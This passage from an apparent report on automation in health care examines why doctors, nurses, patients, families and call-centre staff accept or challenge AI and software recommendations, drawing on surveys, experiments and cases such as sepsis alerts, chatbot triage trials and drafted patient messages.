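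A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study cannot establish that lost skill caused it. Nobody randomly assigned centres to adopt AI, and the researchers had no similar centres without AI to compare them with. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of the examinations with AI, below their earlier rate without it. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as earlier trials had indicated, something else had probably made adenomas harder to find or less common.

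Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the skill but changed their habits, for instance by searching less actively once they were used to a prompt. A change of habit would be easier to reverse. To distinguish lost skill from changed habits, a trial would need to follow doctors for longer, with some of them working without AI throughout.

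Hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement without waiting for such a trial (Diaz, 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*). In the checking model, a loss of skill gives people another reason not to check, because each check becomes slower and less likely to reveal an error.

### When a sepsis alert becomes an order

Nurses often receive a machine's advice as an instruction from another person. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, gave an example in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

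Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The software only flagged a risk, and the protocol and the charge nurse turned the flag into a treatment. The woman may have had sepsis, in which case the alert was correct but the instruction was still dangerous. Hart had no trouble disbelieving it, but he lacked the authority to change the plan and might not have prevailed without a doctor in earshot. This is one nurse's account of an event some years ago. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

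Staff have good reason to question sepsis alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Epic told *Scientific American* that its model had improved outcomes in clinical studies, and that a second version performs better.

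Sepsis software can also spare patients unnecessary treatment. Nursing staff at the University of California recall when every emergency patient went through a laborious sepsis protocol, with repeated checks and fluids. They credit an AI model with picking out the patients who do not need the protocol. A nurse who ignored every alert would lose that benefit.

Some hospitals require nurses to check a machine's alerts rather than simply accept them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one. This guards against blind acceptance, but it takes nurses' attention away from their other work, including patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that care teams still make the decisions and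 that it tests and monitors the tools rigorously.

Hospitals sometimes come to share nurses' doubts about a device. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton in a bone marrow transplant unit, where the nurse Melissa Beebe found its alerts too vague to act on. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems before the device did. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

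### How many nurses disagree, and how many can act on it

National Nurses United surveyed its members from January to March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to calculate patients' acuity, meaning how ill they are and how many hours of nursing they need. Of those, 69% said the result did not match their own assessment. About 12% of respondents worked with computer-generated handover reports, and 48% of those said the reports did not match their assessment.

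The union also asked whether nurses could change the software's assessments. In workplaces where software scores patients' risks or their progress towards discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices use images and sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the assessment.

From these figures, disagreement seems common, and a large minority of nurses seem unable to correct the software. An estimate of required compliance would need the number of nurses who both disagree with the software and cannot correct it, which these figures do not include. The union reported disagreement for acuity scores and handovers, but lack of authority for other tools. Nurses who cannot edit a score also do not necessarily have to act on it. A nurse may be unable to change a "low risk" label, for example, but still be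 free to check on the patient every hour.

The sample probably leans towards critics of AI. The union published the results with a call for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and members with complaints had more reason to respond. Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* describes the union as more outspoken about AI than most US unions. A mismatch between the software's assessment and the nurse's also does not prove that the software was wrong, since nobody compared the two with what the patients turned out to need.

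Nurses outside the union's survey sound more favourable to AI in general. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports strong belief in AI's potential among more than 500 US nurses. Rossetti (2026), who has a patent interest in a warning system for hospitals, quotes a nurse from a national study who welcomes AI but thinks it "shouldn't be the end all be all". A nurse can welcome AI in general and still distrust a given acuity score. None of these surveys measured how often nurses believe a particular recommendation. The nearest figure is still the acceptance rate in Choudhury's pilot study.

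Formal authority to overrule software may be little use to a nurse who cannot explain why the software is wrong. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, an intensive-care nurse recalls a change to acuity scores that nobody on the unit understood. Nurses could previously point to a score when arguing that a patient needed their own nurse, but the new scores no longer helped them make that case. Nurses at Keck Medicine in Los Angeles also found their new acuity software harder to understand than the old system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*. Keck replied that the software only informs the decision, and its managers issued a memo giving a registered nurse the final say on nursing hours. But a nurse who wants more staff than the software recommends still has to persuade someone to send them.

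### The AI Now report

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), which the AI Now Institute published in November, is the fullest recent account of nurses' experience. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She has spent a week looking for someone who can override the software that gave her a shift she had asked not to work. The report lists the AI tools a nurse may meet in a day and examines three closely: the scheduling software Timpani, the patient monitor Oxevision and Epic's charting tools.

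Wells and Park ran eight focus groups with a total of 16 registered nurses from six states, and held a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to the Chinese news service Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026). All participants belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that such a small sample cannot show how common these experiences are or how they differ between types of hospital.

They are also open about their position. They call AI a marketing term, describe its arrival in hospitals as haphazard and "seemingly covert", and blame understaffing on cost-cutting rather than a shortage of nurses. They think technical benchmarks are not enough to judge a tool, because tools also shift power within a hospital. They left out older scoring systems that add up points under fixed rules, such as the Braden scale for pressure sore risk. A protocol can require a nurse to follow one of those just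 as strictly, so the report cannot show how much of the loss of authority is new.

The scheduling tool Timpani has drawn the most public argument. Nurses said it had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA Healthcare, a hospital chain, developed the tool with the software company Palantir and uses it in more than 130 hospitals. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure how well Timpani works, and that it has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. The company has also said that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, as Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) recounts from a report in Wired.

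HCA is right about the sample. Its point that nursing leaders can change schedules is compatible with the nurses' complaint, because that power does little for a nurse who cannot get a manager to use it. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, told Wired that she had requested 50 shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time. Retzloff is a leader in the same union, so the survey, the focus groups and some of the press interviews all draw on one organization's members. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

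Staff schedules affect what nurses can do with clinical advice. Retzloff described shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, and said she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided them. A nurse in that position has less time to check anything, including alerts.

### Nursing homes and home care

Nursing homes and home care are largely missing from this evidence. The experiments used doctors, nurses, pilots and students, and the union's material comes mainly from hospitals. Care aides do much of the daily work in nursing homes and private homes, and they usually have less training than nurses and less standing to challenge a plan. They also see the same people every day, so they may notice a wrong recommendation quickly, but they may have nobody on hand to tell.

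Care workers may defer to an algorithm because they lack the authority to decide, whether or not they believe its answer. Colin Lecher described such a case from home care in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). Assessors in Arkansas had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help the state would fund for disabled people at home, and one had given Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, 56 hours a week. In 2016, after the state had switched to an algorithm, another assessor visited Dobbs and entered the answers to a list of questions into a computer. The algorithm allotted 32 hours. The assessor had seen Dobbs's condition in person but no longer set the hours.

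## Why do patients and families defer?

Patients and relatives usually know less medicine than the staff do and depend on the service for whatever happens next, so they have reason to defer even though no manager checks whether they followed the software. How the advice reaches them also matters. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot knows that a machine is answering and can put the same question to somebody else, but a person who hears the machine's conclusion from a nurse or call handler may not know that software was involved.

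### Who asks a chatbot, and who checks the answer

About a third of US adults (32%) had used an AI chatbot for health information in the previous year, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. Most of these users wanted quick advice, but 19% gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular one. If the alternative is no advice at all, following a chatbot is not necessarily a sign of too much trust. Time matters as well. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment is worth an appointment.

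Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports from the same poll that about 42% of people who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional. Many of them may have been right not to, because minor complaints often need no appointment. A later KFF poll found that most users were confident they could tell true health information from false, and KFF suggests this may be why few of them check it.

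An online survey gives a rough idea of how often people act on chatbots' health advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, questioned 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. People were less likely to follow advice from chatbots than from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, but also less likely to cross-check it.

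### Telling good answers from bad

The best-known experiments on lay trust are by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025). They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. In one experiment, 96 members of the public then rated a mixture of answers without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written each one.

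| | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

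However, "low accuracy" answers were not always wrong. An answer fell into that group if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, since some were hurried forum posts full of typing errors. Participants found even the less accurate AI answers easier to understand than the doctors', so they may have been rewarding clear writing. The experiment shows that laypeople struggle to judge accuracy from a single written answer, but it is poor evidence that they trust a machine more than a doctor they have met.

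A newer study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), found people better at spotting errors. It showed 115 people 15 AI-generated chatbot exchanges about five health problems, and five of the exchanges contained inaccurate advice. Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that each accurate answer was accurate. The share who agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate ranged from 11% for advice on heartburn to 36% for advice on a headache with disturbed vision, and was 27% for chest pain. Neither age nor confidence in understanding health information predicted how much people trusted the advice.

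The study's design may have made the errors easier to find. Participants saw three answers to each problem, two accurate and one inaccurate, and could notice which one disagreed with the others. A person at home usually sees only one answer and can't make that comparison. The order was also not random, and participants most often rejected the two wrong answers near the end of the list, which could be because they had improved with practice. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's help.

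In both studies, participants only said what they would do about somebody else's symptoms. Neither study recorded participants' views before they read the advice, so unlike the experiments on clinicians, these studies can't show how many people changed their minds after reading it.

Poor judgement does more harm the more often the chatbot is wrong. HealthDay (2026) reports a test of five chatbots in which two experts found 49.6% of answers problematic. However, the questions came from subjects prone to misinformation, such as vaccines and stem cells, and the models dated from February 2025. The physician Oni Blackstock cites a February 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, a product built for medical questions, wrongly advised delay in half the emergency test cases. Neither figure measures how often chatbots are wrong on everyday questions.

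### What the chatbot is told

A chatbot can only use what the patient tells it. In the largest trial of the public using chatbots to assess symptoms, doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do next. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

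The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the full scenarios directly, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Too much deference cannot explain most of that gap, because participants would have named far more conditions correctly if they had been given the models' answers to the full scenarios and copied them. Many left out important details. One reported severe stomach pains without their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, attributes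 about half of the mistakes to user error. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users found hard to tell apart.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage. One described a sudden headache, the worst ever, and the model advised going to the emergency room. The other described a "terrible" headache, and the model suggested resting in a dark room. Anyone who followed the second answer would have made a commission error, and could not have known which words had changed the advice.

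The trial used invented cases and tested a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI says current versions are about six times as likely to reply with a follow-up question, which should help when details are missing. It would help less with choosing what to do, which the older models got wrong in more than 40% of cases even when they had all the facts.

A patient's distrust of an AI can make its advice worse. In an experiment by Reis and colleagues (2026), described by Cambridge Judge Business School, people reported symptoms for a fictional triage. Those who believed they were writing to an AI gave poorer reports than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, attributes this to distrust but says its causes are not well understood. A patient might be too suspicious to describe the problem properly but still act on the answer because no other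 is available that evening.

### Parents and other carers

Parents often have to make decisions for a child, sometimes one too young to describe the symptoms. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) asked 116 parents to rate health text written either by an expert or by ChatGPT under an expert's supervision. The parents saw little difference, but where they did see one, they rated the ChatGPT text as more trustworthy and accurate and said they would be more likely to rely on it. Since an expert had supervised that text, relying on it may have been reasonable.

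*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,146 ratings of GPT-4o's answers about childhood infections, given by 191 parents and other main carers. Beforehand, the carers ranked accuracy and credibility as most important, but in their ratings, usefulness had the strongest link with overall satisfaction. Each extra point for usefulness, on a five-point scale, went with about 2.5 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. This is plausible because a parent can see at once whether an answer explains what to do next but often cannot tell whether it is correct. The study did not test whether anyone would accept a useful-sounding answer that was wrong.

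Access matters to parents too. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, parents of children with chronic rheumatic conditions valued being able to turn to a chatbot when no health professional was available. But in *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, Powell (2026) reports a survey in which 76% of parents were less than comfortable with mental health chatbots for children.

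All these carers were looking after children, and the results may not carry over to someone caring for an older or disabled relative. A parent's question about a fever usually concerns the next few days, whereas a daughter may rely on a fall sensor in her father's flat for years. If the sensor has always worked, she has some reason to assume he is well when it is silent, and she would then miss a fall it failed to detect, which is an omission error. But she might trust it less than a visiting nurse would, because she knows how he normally moves. Both possibilities are inferences from research on people using automation at work.

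### When a nurse or call handler passes it on

The daughter who rings about her father's swollen ankles hears that he is on "routine follow-up". To challenge the prediction behind that phrase, she would first have to suspect that a prediction had been made. She would then need to find out what information it used and reach somebody who could change the plan, all while deciding whether to take him to the emergency department that night.

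Experiments support the idea that she would not recognise the software's part in the plan. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and the participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The experiment used written answers, but it is fairly safe to infer that people would do no better on the telephone, where a call handler reads the message aloud in a human voice.

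Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether a human source makes advice more believable. They showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient received advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it came from the nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. They were also more likely to say the patient should follow the nurse's advice, but only by about 0.15 on a four-point scale.

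A machine's conclusion may therefore gain some credibility when a nurse delivers it. The gain could be smaller in ordinary life, because Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who misidentified the source. The gain may also depend on the quality of the advice. When Shekar's team randomly labelled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, the "doctor" label increased trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the less accurate ones.

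Landrum's participants cared at least as much about whether the advice matched their expectations as about its source. All the advice on diet and chest pain was correct, but some of it was surprising, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. People found surprising advice less credible whatever its source, and the difference was larger for chest pain than for diet. The daughter may therefore resist the call handler's reassurance if swollen ankles alarm her. Families are probably most likely to accept a mistaken recommendation when it fits what they already believed or hoped.

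The two remaining obstacles are inferred from research on people who used software directly. The daughter cannot see that the score was calculated at discharge, before the swelling began, and she has to decide quickly, like a parent who rings NHS 111, the English advice line, about a child at night. Romeo and Conti, and Rosbach's team, linked these two difficulties to greater reliance on software.

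She may also defer because she will need the same hospital next week and does not want a reputation for being difficult. In *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, a survey unrelated to AI, 988 people in Britain said that treatment, or a lack of access to it, had harmed them. About 67% had talked to friends and family about it, 32% had raised it with the provider responsible and 17% had made a formal complaint. Fear of damaging a relationship could partly explain the low figures, but so could illness, lack of time or doubt that complaining would help.

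Families' silence is therefore weak evidence of what they believe. The daughter may be convinced that the plan is wrong but still wait for the call on day 14 because she sees no other route. Unlike the call handler, she isn't bound by a rule, but the effect on her father is much the same. Other families disagree openly, such as those who contest an insurer's refusal to pay for care.

A chatbot can give relatives a reason to speak up. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* includes 524 patients who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor. About 58% described the doctor's reaction as collaborative, and only 8% as dismissive or defensive. These patients had already decided to raise the subject. A call handler working from a script may have much less room to respond than a doctor.

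### Distrust and blame

Many people say they do not want AI in their care. The University of Michigan's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* reports that 65.8% of US adults surveyed in 2023 had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* describes a January 2025 experiment in which 1,276 adults saw invented advertisements for doctors. They rated the doctors as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic when the advertisements mentioned AI.

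People express this distrust when a question or an advertisement has told them about the AI. Shekar's participants, who had no such cue, rated the AI's answers at least as highly as the doctors'. Trust also varies with the risk involved. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), laypeople trusted chatbots with lower-risk health questions. In the Michigan survey, people with more general trust in their health system were more likely to believe it would protect them from harm by AI. Such people may accept a recommendation because the hospital endorses it, whatever they think of the software.

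Patients can also think less of a doctor when a machine contradicts them. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes a simulated stress-management session in which a language model played the doctor. The doctor seemed lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed with them. If the same happens with real doctors, one who overrides the software in front of a patient may have to regain some of the patient's trust.

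Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave people written descriptions of adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the results, people held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when only a doctor was, and were more likely to consider legal action. Bernstein's mock jurors were slightly more lenient when an AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, but they were judging the radiologist rather than the hospital, which people may hold responsible for choosing to use AI.

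People who defer before an injury may still blame the hospital afterwards. Choi's participants knew about both the AI and the harm, while the daughter on the telephone knows about neither. The participants blamed the hospital less when the doctor had worked closely with the AI and combined its output with an independent assessment. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That description would be fair where doctors make their own assessment, but if they have no time to, it could reassure families about a check that never took place.

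## What do scripts do to the judgement of service staff?

A script is wording, or an order of questions, that staff must or should follow. The call handler who tells the daughter about "routine follow-up" is reading from one. In care, scripts include the NHS Pathways questions that call handlers use on England's 111 line and the talking points of naviHealth, a US company that manages care after hospital stays. Most research on scripts comes from restaurants, hotels, sales and technical support, where a bad answer seldom injures anyone, but it can still show what people do with their own judgement when someone else supplies the wording.

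### Why organisations use scripts

A script shortens training, because new employees can use the right words before they learn the reasons for them. It also saves time and makes service more consistent. The sociologist Robin Leidner studied scripted work for her 1993 book *Fast Food, Fast Talk*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Service With a Scripted Smile* (1993), she found that routines let employers use cheaper, less skilled workers.

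Employers also use scripts to protect themselves, since a lawyer can approve a sentence once and the company can later show what its staff were supposed to tell customers. Supervisors find it easier to mark a call against a fixed text than to judge whether a free conversation went well. The call centre in *Language management and language work in a multilingual call center* (2019) used scripts to teach, assess and monitor fluency in another language.

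Scripts can protect patients, because a call handler who has to ask every caller about chest pain is less likely to forget the question at the end of a long shift. *Dimensions of Job Scripting in Services Organisations* (1991) separates how much thought a script requires from how much variation it permits. A call handler who must ask about chest pain can still judge the answer, unless the script also dictates what to say next.

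### What staff and customers make of them

For her research in 1986 and 1987, Leidner attended McDonald's training centre and worked behind the counter, then sat in on training at Combined Insurance and went out with its sales agents. McDonald's workers memorised the Six Steps of Window Service. They liked the routine because it made the job easier, but resented having to stay polite to rude customers.

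Combined Insurance went further and wanted to change what its agents thought and felt as well as what they said. Its trainees rehearsed gestures, intonation and eye contact along with the sales script, and several times a day they stood up and shouted that they felt healthy, happy and terrific. A hospital that only needs its call handlers to read out a date does not need them to believe in the script.

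Leidner expected to find the routines oppressive but came away with a mixed view. She thought rigid routines provoke customers to behave badly towards employees who have no authority to change anything. Commentators have been harsher. Dollars & Sense's *Scripted Talk* blames regimented service work for alienation, stress and high staff turnover, but it argues against this style of management without testing its effects.

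Researchers who watched people at work found that staff often adapt their scripts. In *Text trajectories in a multilingual call centre*, Woydack and Rampton (2016) followed calling scripts from production to use and saw agents change them, individually and together. *Improvisational choreography in teleservice work*, by Whalen, Whalen and Henderson, describes telephone sales staff improvising within their routines. Chan and Chandra Sagaran (2019) recorded conversations at a fast-food counter and also found that staff varied in how they carried out the prescribed script.

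These studies are evidence against the idea that scripts make staff act mechanically, but they mostly concern how staff word things. A salesperson risks little by rewording a greeting, but a call handler who tells a caller to ignore the booked date and come in tonight has changed the decision itself.

Customers' reactions to scripts depend on the kind of service. Victorino, Verma and Wardell (2013), in *Script Usage in Standardized and Customized Service Encounters*, used videos with different amounts of scripting. More scripting made no difference to perceived quality when the service was standardized, but viewers rated customized service lowest when it was mostly scripted. Victorino, Bolinger and Verma (2012), in *Service Scripting and Authenticity*, found that almost half of 2,407 US hospitality customers had a generally negative view of scripted service. A call about a sick father is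 closer to customized service, so the daughter may well have a low opinion of the reply, though she can still go along with it.

### Software that proposes the words

A language model can suggest a reply to a particular customer, and the employee decides whether to send it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software, most of them in the Philippines. During the study, 1,636 of the agents used an assistant built on GPT-3. Its maker had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Only the agents saw its suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

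The assistant helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, counting those they retyped in similar words, and this rate rose over time. The third of agents who initially followed suggestions least began below 20%, and their rate rose by more than half within five months. The most skilled agents increased theirs as quickly as everyone else, although the quality of their chats had declined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think some agents may have begun to rely too much on the suggestions because an adequate answer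 was always available.

No rule required agents to accept a suggestion, but their pay gave them a reason to. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. An agent could send a suggestion they thought mediocre because it was quick, and the adherence rate would not show what they thought of it.

Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. However, breakdowns were rare, and the researchers could measure only the length of these chats, not whether the agents solved the problem.

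*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them could use an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. On an average day, an agent with access used the assistant's suggestions in about 29% of chats. Agents sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them, and unedited use rose over the four weeks while edited use stayed about level.

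Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, and customers rated them slightly higher, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often gave brief replies of agreement. Hearing less from the customer may do little harm when the matter is a refund and the order history is on the screen, but on a call about heart failure, the caller could leave out the detail that contradicts the recommendation.

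As in the earlier study, the best agents did worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent more time away in other chats when they used the assistant, so interrupted attention may explain the decline better than misplaced trust does.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals now use similar software to draft replies to patients' written messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

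At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits. So on each faulty draft, at least four doctors changed something but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have judged those doctors careful. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, while 90% said they trusted the software's performance.

The simulation had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, some of whom might also have missed the blood clot. It therefore measures how well doctors catch errors in a draft, but not how many errors the drafts cause.

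Clinicians seem choosier in practice. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages, in which clinicians used the available drafts about 20% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. Low use limits the damage, but it does not show that clinicians reject the right drafts, because they may skip the ones that would take longest to edit.

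Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared language models' drafts with clinicians' own replies to patient messages. On 300 real messages, three small models with no special training for the task reproduced about a quarter of the content of the clinicians' replies. Only 7% of what the models wrote matched anything in those replies. A mismatch is not necessarily an error, because two clinicians may also answer the same message differently.

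The drafts were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. A doctor can see a wrong drug name on the screen, but has to think of a missing question unprompted. If a patient writes that her leg hurts, a draft with sensible advice about rest may distract the doctor from asking whether the leg is swollen.

Newer drafts are better written. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They preferred drafts from two models the hospital managed itself to drafts from the records supplier Epic, and thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. A doctor who judges a draft by how finished it looks could therefore check the newer drafts less, although their correctness improved less than their tone.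 Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on Seegmiller's study, does not expect portals to send patients replies that no clinician has edited, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

### Automated calls

An automated call has no employee who could depart from the script. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) points out that clinicians may be unable to review every sentence before the patient hears it. Safety then depends heavily on whether the system passes the right cases to a person.

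*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of such a handover with 2,164 outpatients. Half dealt mainly with an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the system detected that an answer was uncertain. These patients were more satisfied than those who dealt only with nurses, and they had to revisit the same question less often. But the system failed to flag six of the 40 answers that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. Even nurses who are sceptical of the software will miss such answers if they wait for a flag.

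Automated calls often fail to reach patients. In *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, a 2026 trial, only 2,720 of 5,498 automated call attempts connected. Patients in the programme attended more outpatient appointments than the control group, though the calls were only one part of the programme. A hospital that took the absence of a reported problem as a sign that all was well would make an omission error about anyone it had failed to reach.

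There is still little research on these calls. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* notes that most studies of AI in health care concern tools for clinicians or text chatbots for patients. One earlier trial by Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, set out to test whether such calls were feasible.

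### How a sentence can discourage a challenge

The wording of a reply can affect whether a caller objects. Here are two invented replies to the daughter's call on the fifth day, the first closed and the other open:

> "Your father has been assessed as low risk, so his call is booked for day 14. We can only bring that forward if there is evidence of exceptional clinical need. Thank you for calling."

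> "When your father left hospital, a computer program rated him low risk and suggested a call after 14 days. That was before his ankles swelled. The heart failure nurse can change the plan, and I'm putting you through now. If he gets short of breath, call an ambulance."

| | Closed reply | Open reply |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the rating | A settled fact | A prediction from five days ago |
| Who can change the plan | Nobody named | The heart failure nurse |
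| What the daughter must show | "Exceptional clinical need" | Nothing beyond what she has seen |
| What happens next | The call ends | She speaks to the nurse |

Nothing in the closed reply is false. "Has been assessed" is accurate, but it doesn't mention the software or the date, and the daughter most needs the date. The reply also demands evidence. She already has it, but she doesn't know that swollen ankles count, and a layperson will hesitate to call anything an exceptional clinical need.

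The closed wording also restricts the call handler. Someone who thinks the father needs a visit has no approved way to say so and would have to depart from the script to help. The open wording lets the call handler act on the same doubt while following the script. This only works if the nurse answers the telephone and has the authority to change the plan; otherwise the reply is friendlier but still gives the caller no way to get the plan changed.

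Open wording takes more staff time, because many callers will question plans that are right. Suppose 1,000 families ring and 20 of them have been given a wrong plan. With closed wording, 5 of those 20 object, along with 50 of the other 980. With open wording, 15 of the 20 object, along with 300 of the 980. The service catches ten more errors but handles 260 more transfers. If each transfer takes five minutes, nurses spend a little over two hours for every extra error they catch. That could be worthwhile for heart failure but not for a routine hearing test. A service could save some of this time by offering the transfer only to callers who report a change since the plan was made.

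Those numbers are invented too. None of the studies described here compared how often people accepted a wrong recommendation under closed and open wording. The nearest measure comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that customers' requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%, from about 6% of chats, after agents got the assistant. They read this as a sign that customers had more confidence in the agents. Better help and the assistant's more empathetic phrasing may each explain part of the fall. The study did not establish whether the customers who stopped asking for a manager had received correct answers.

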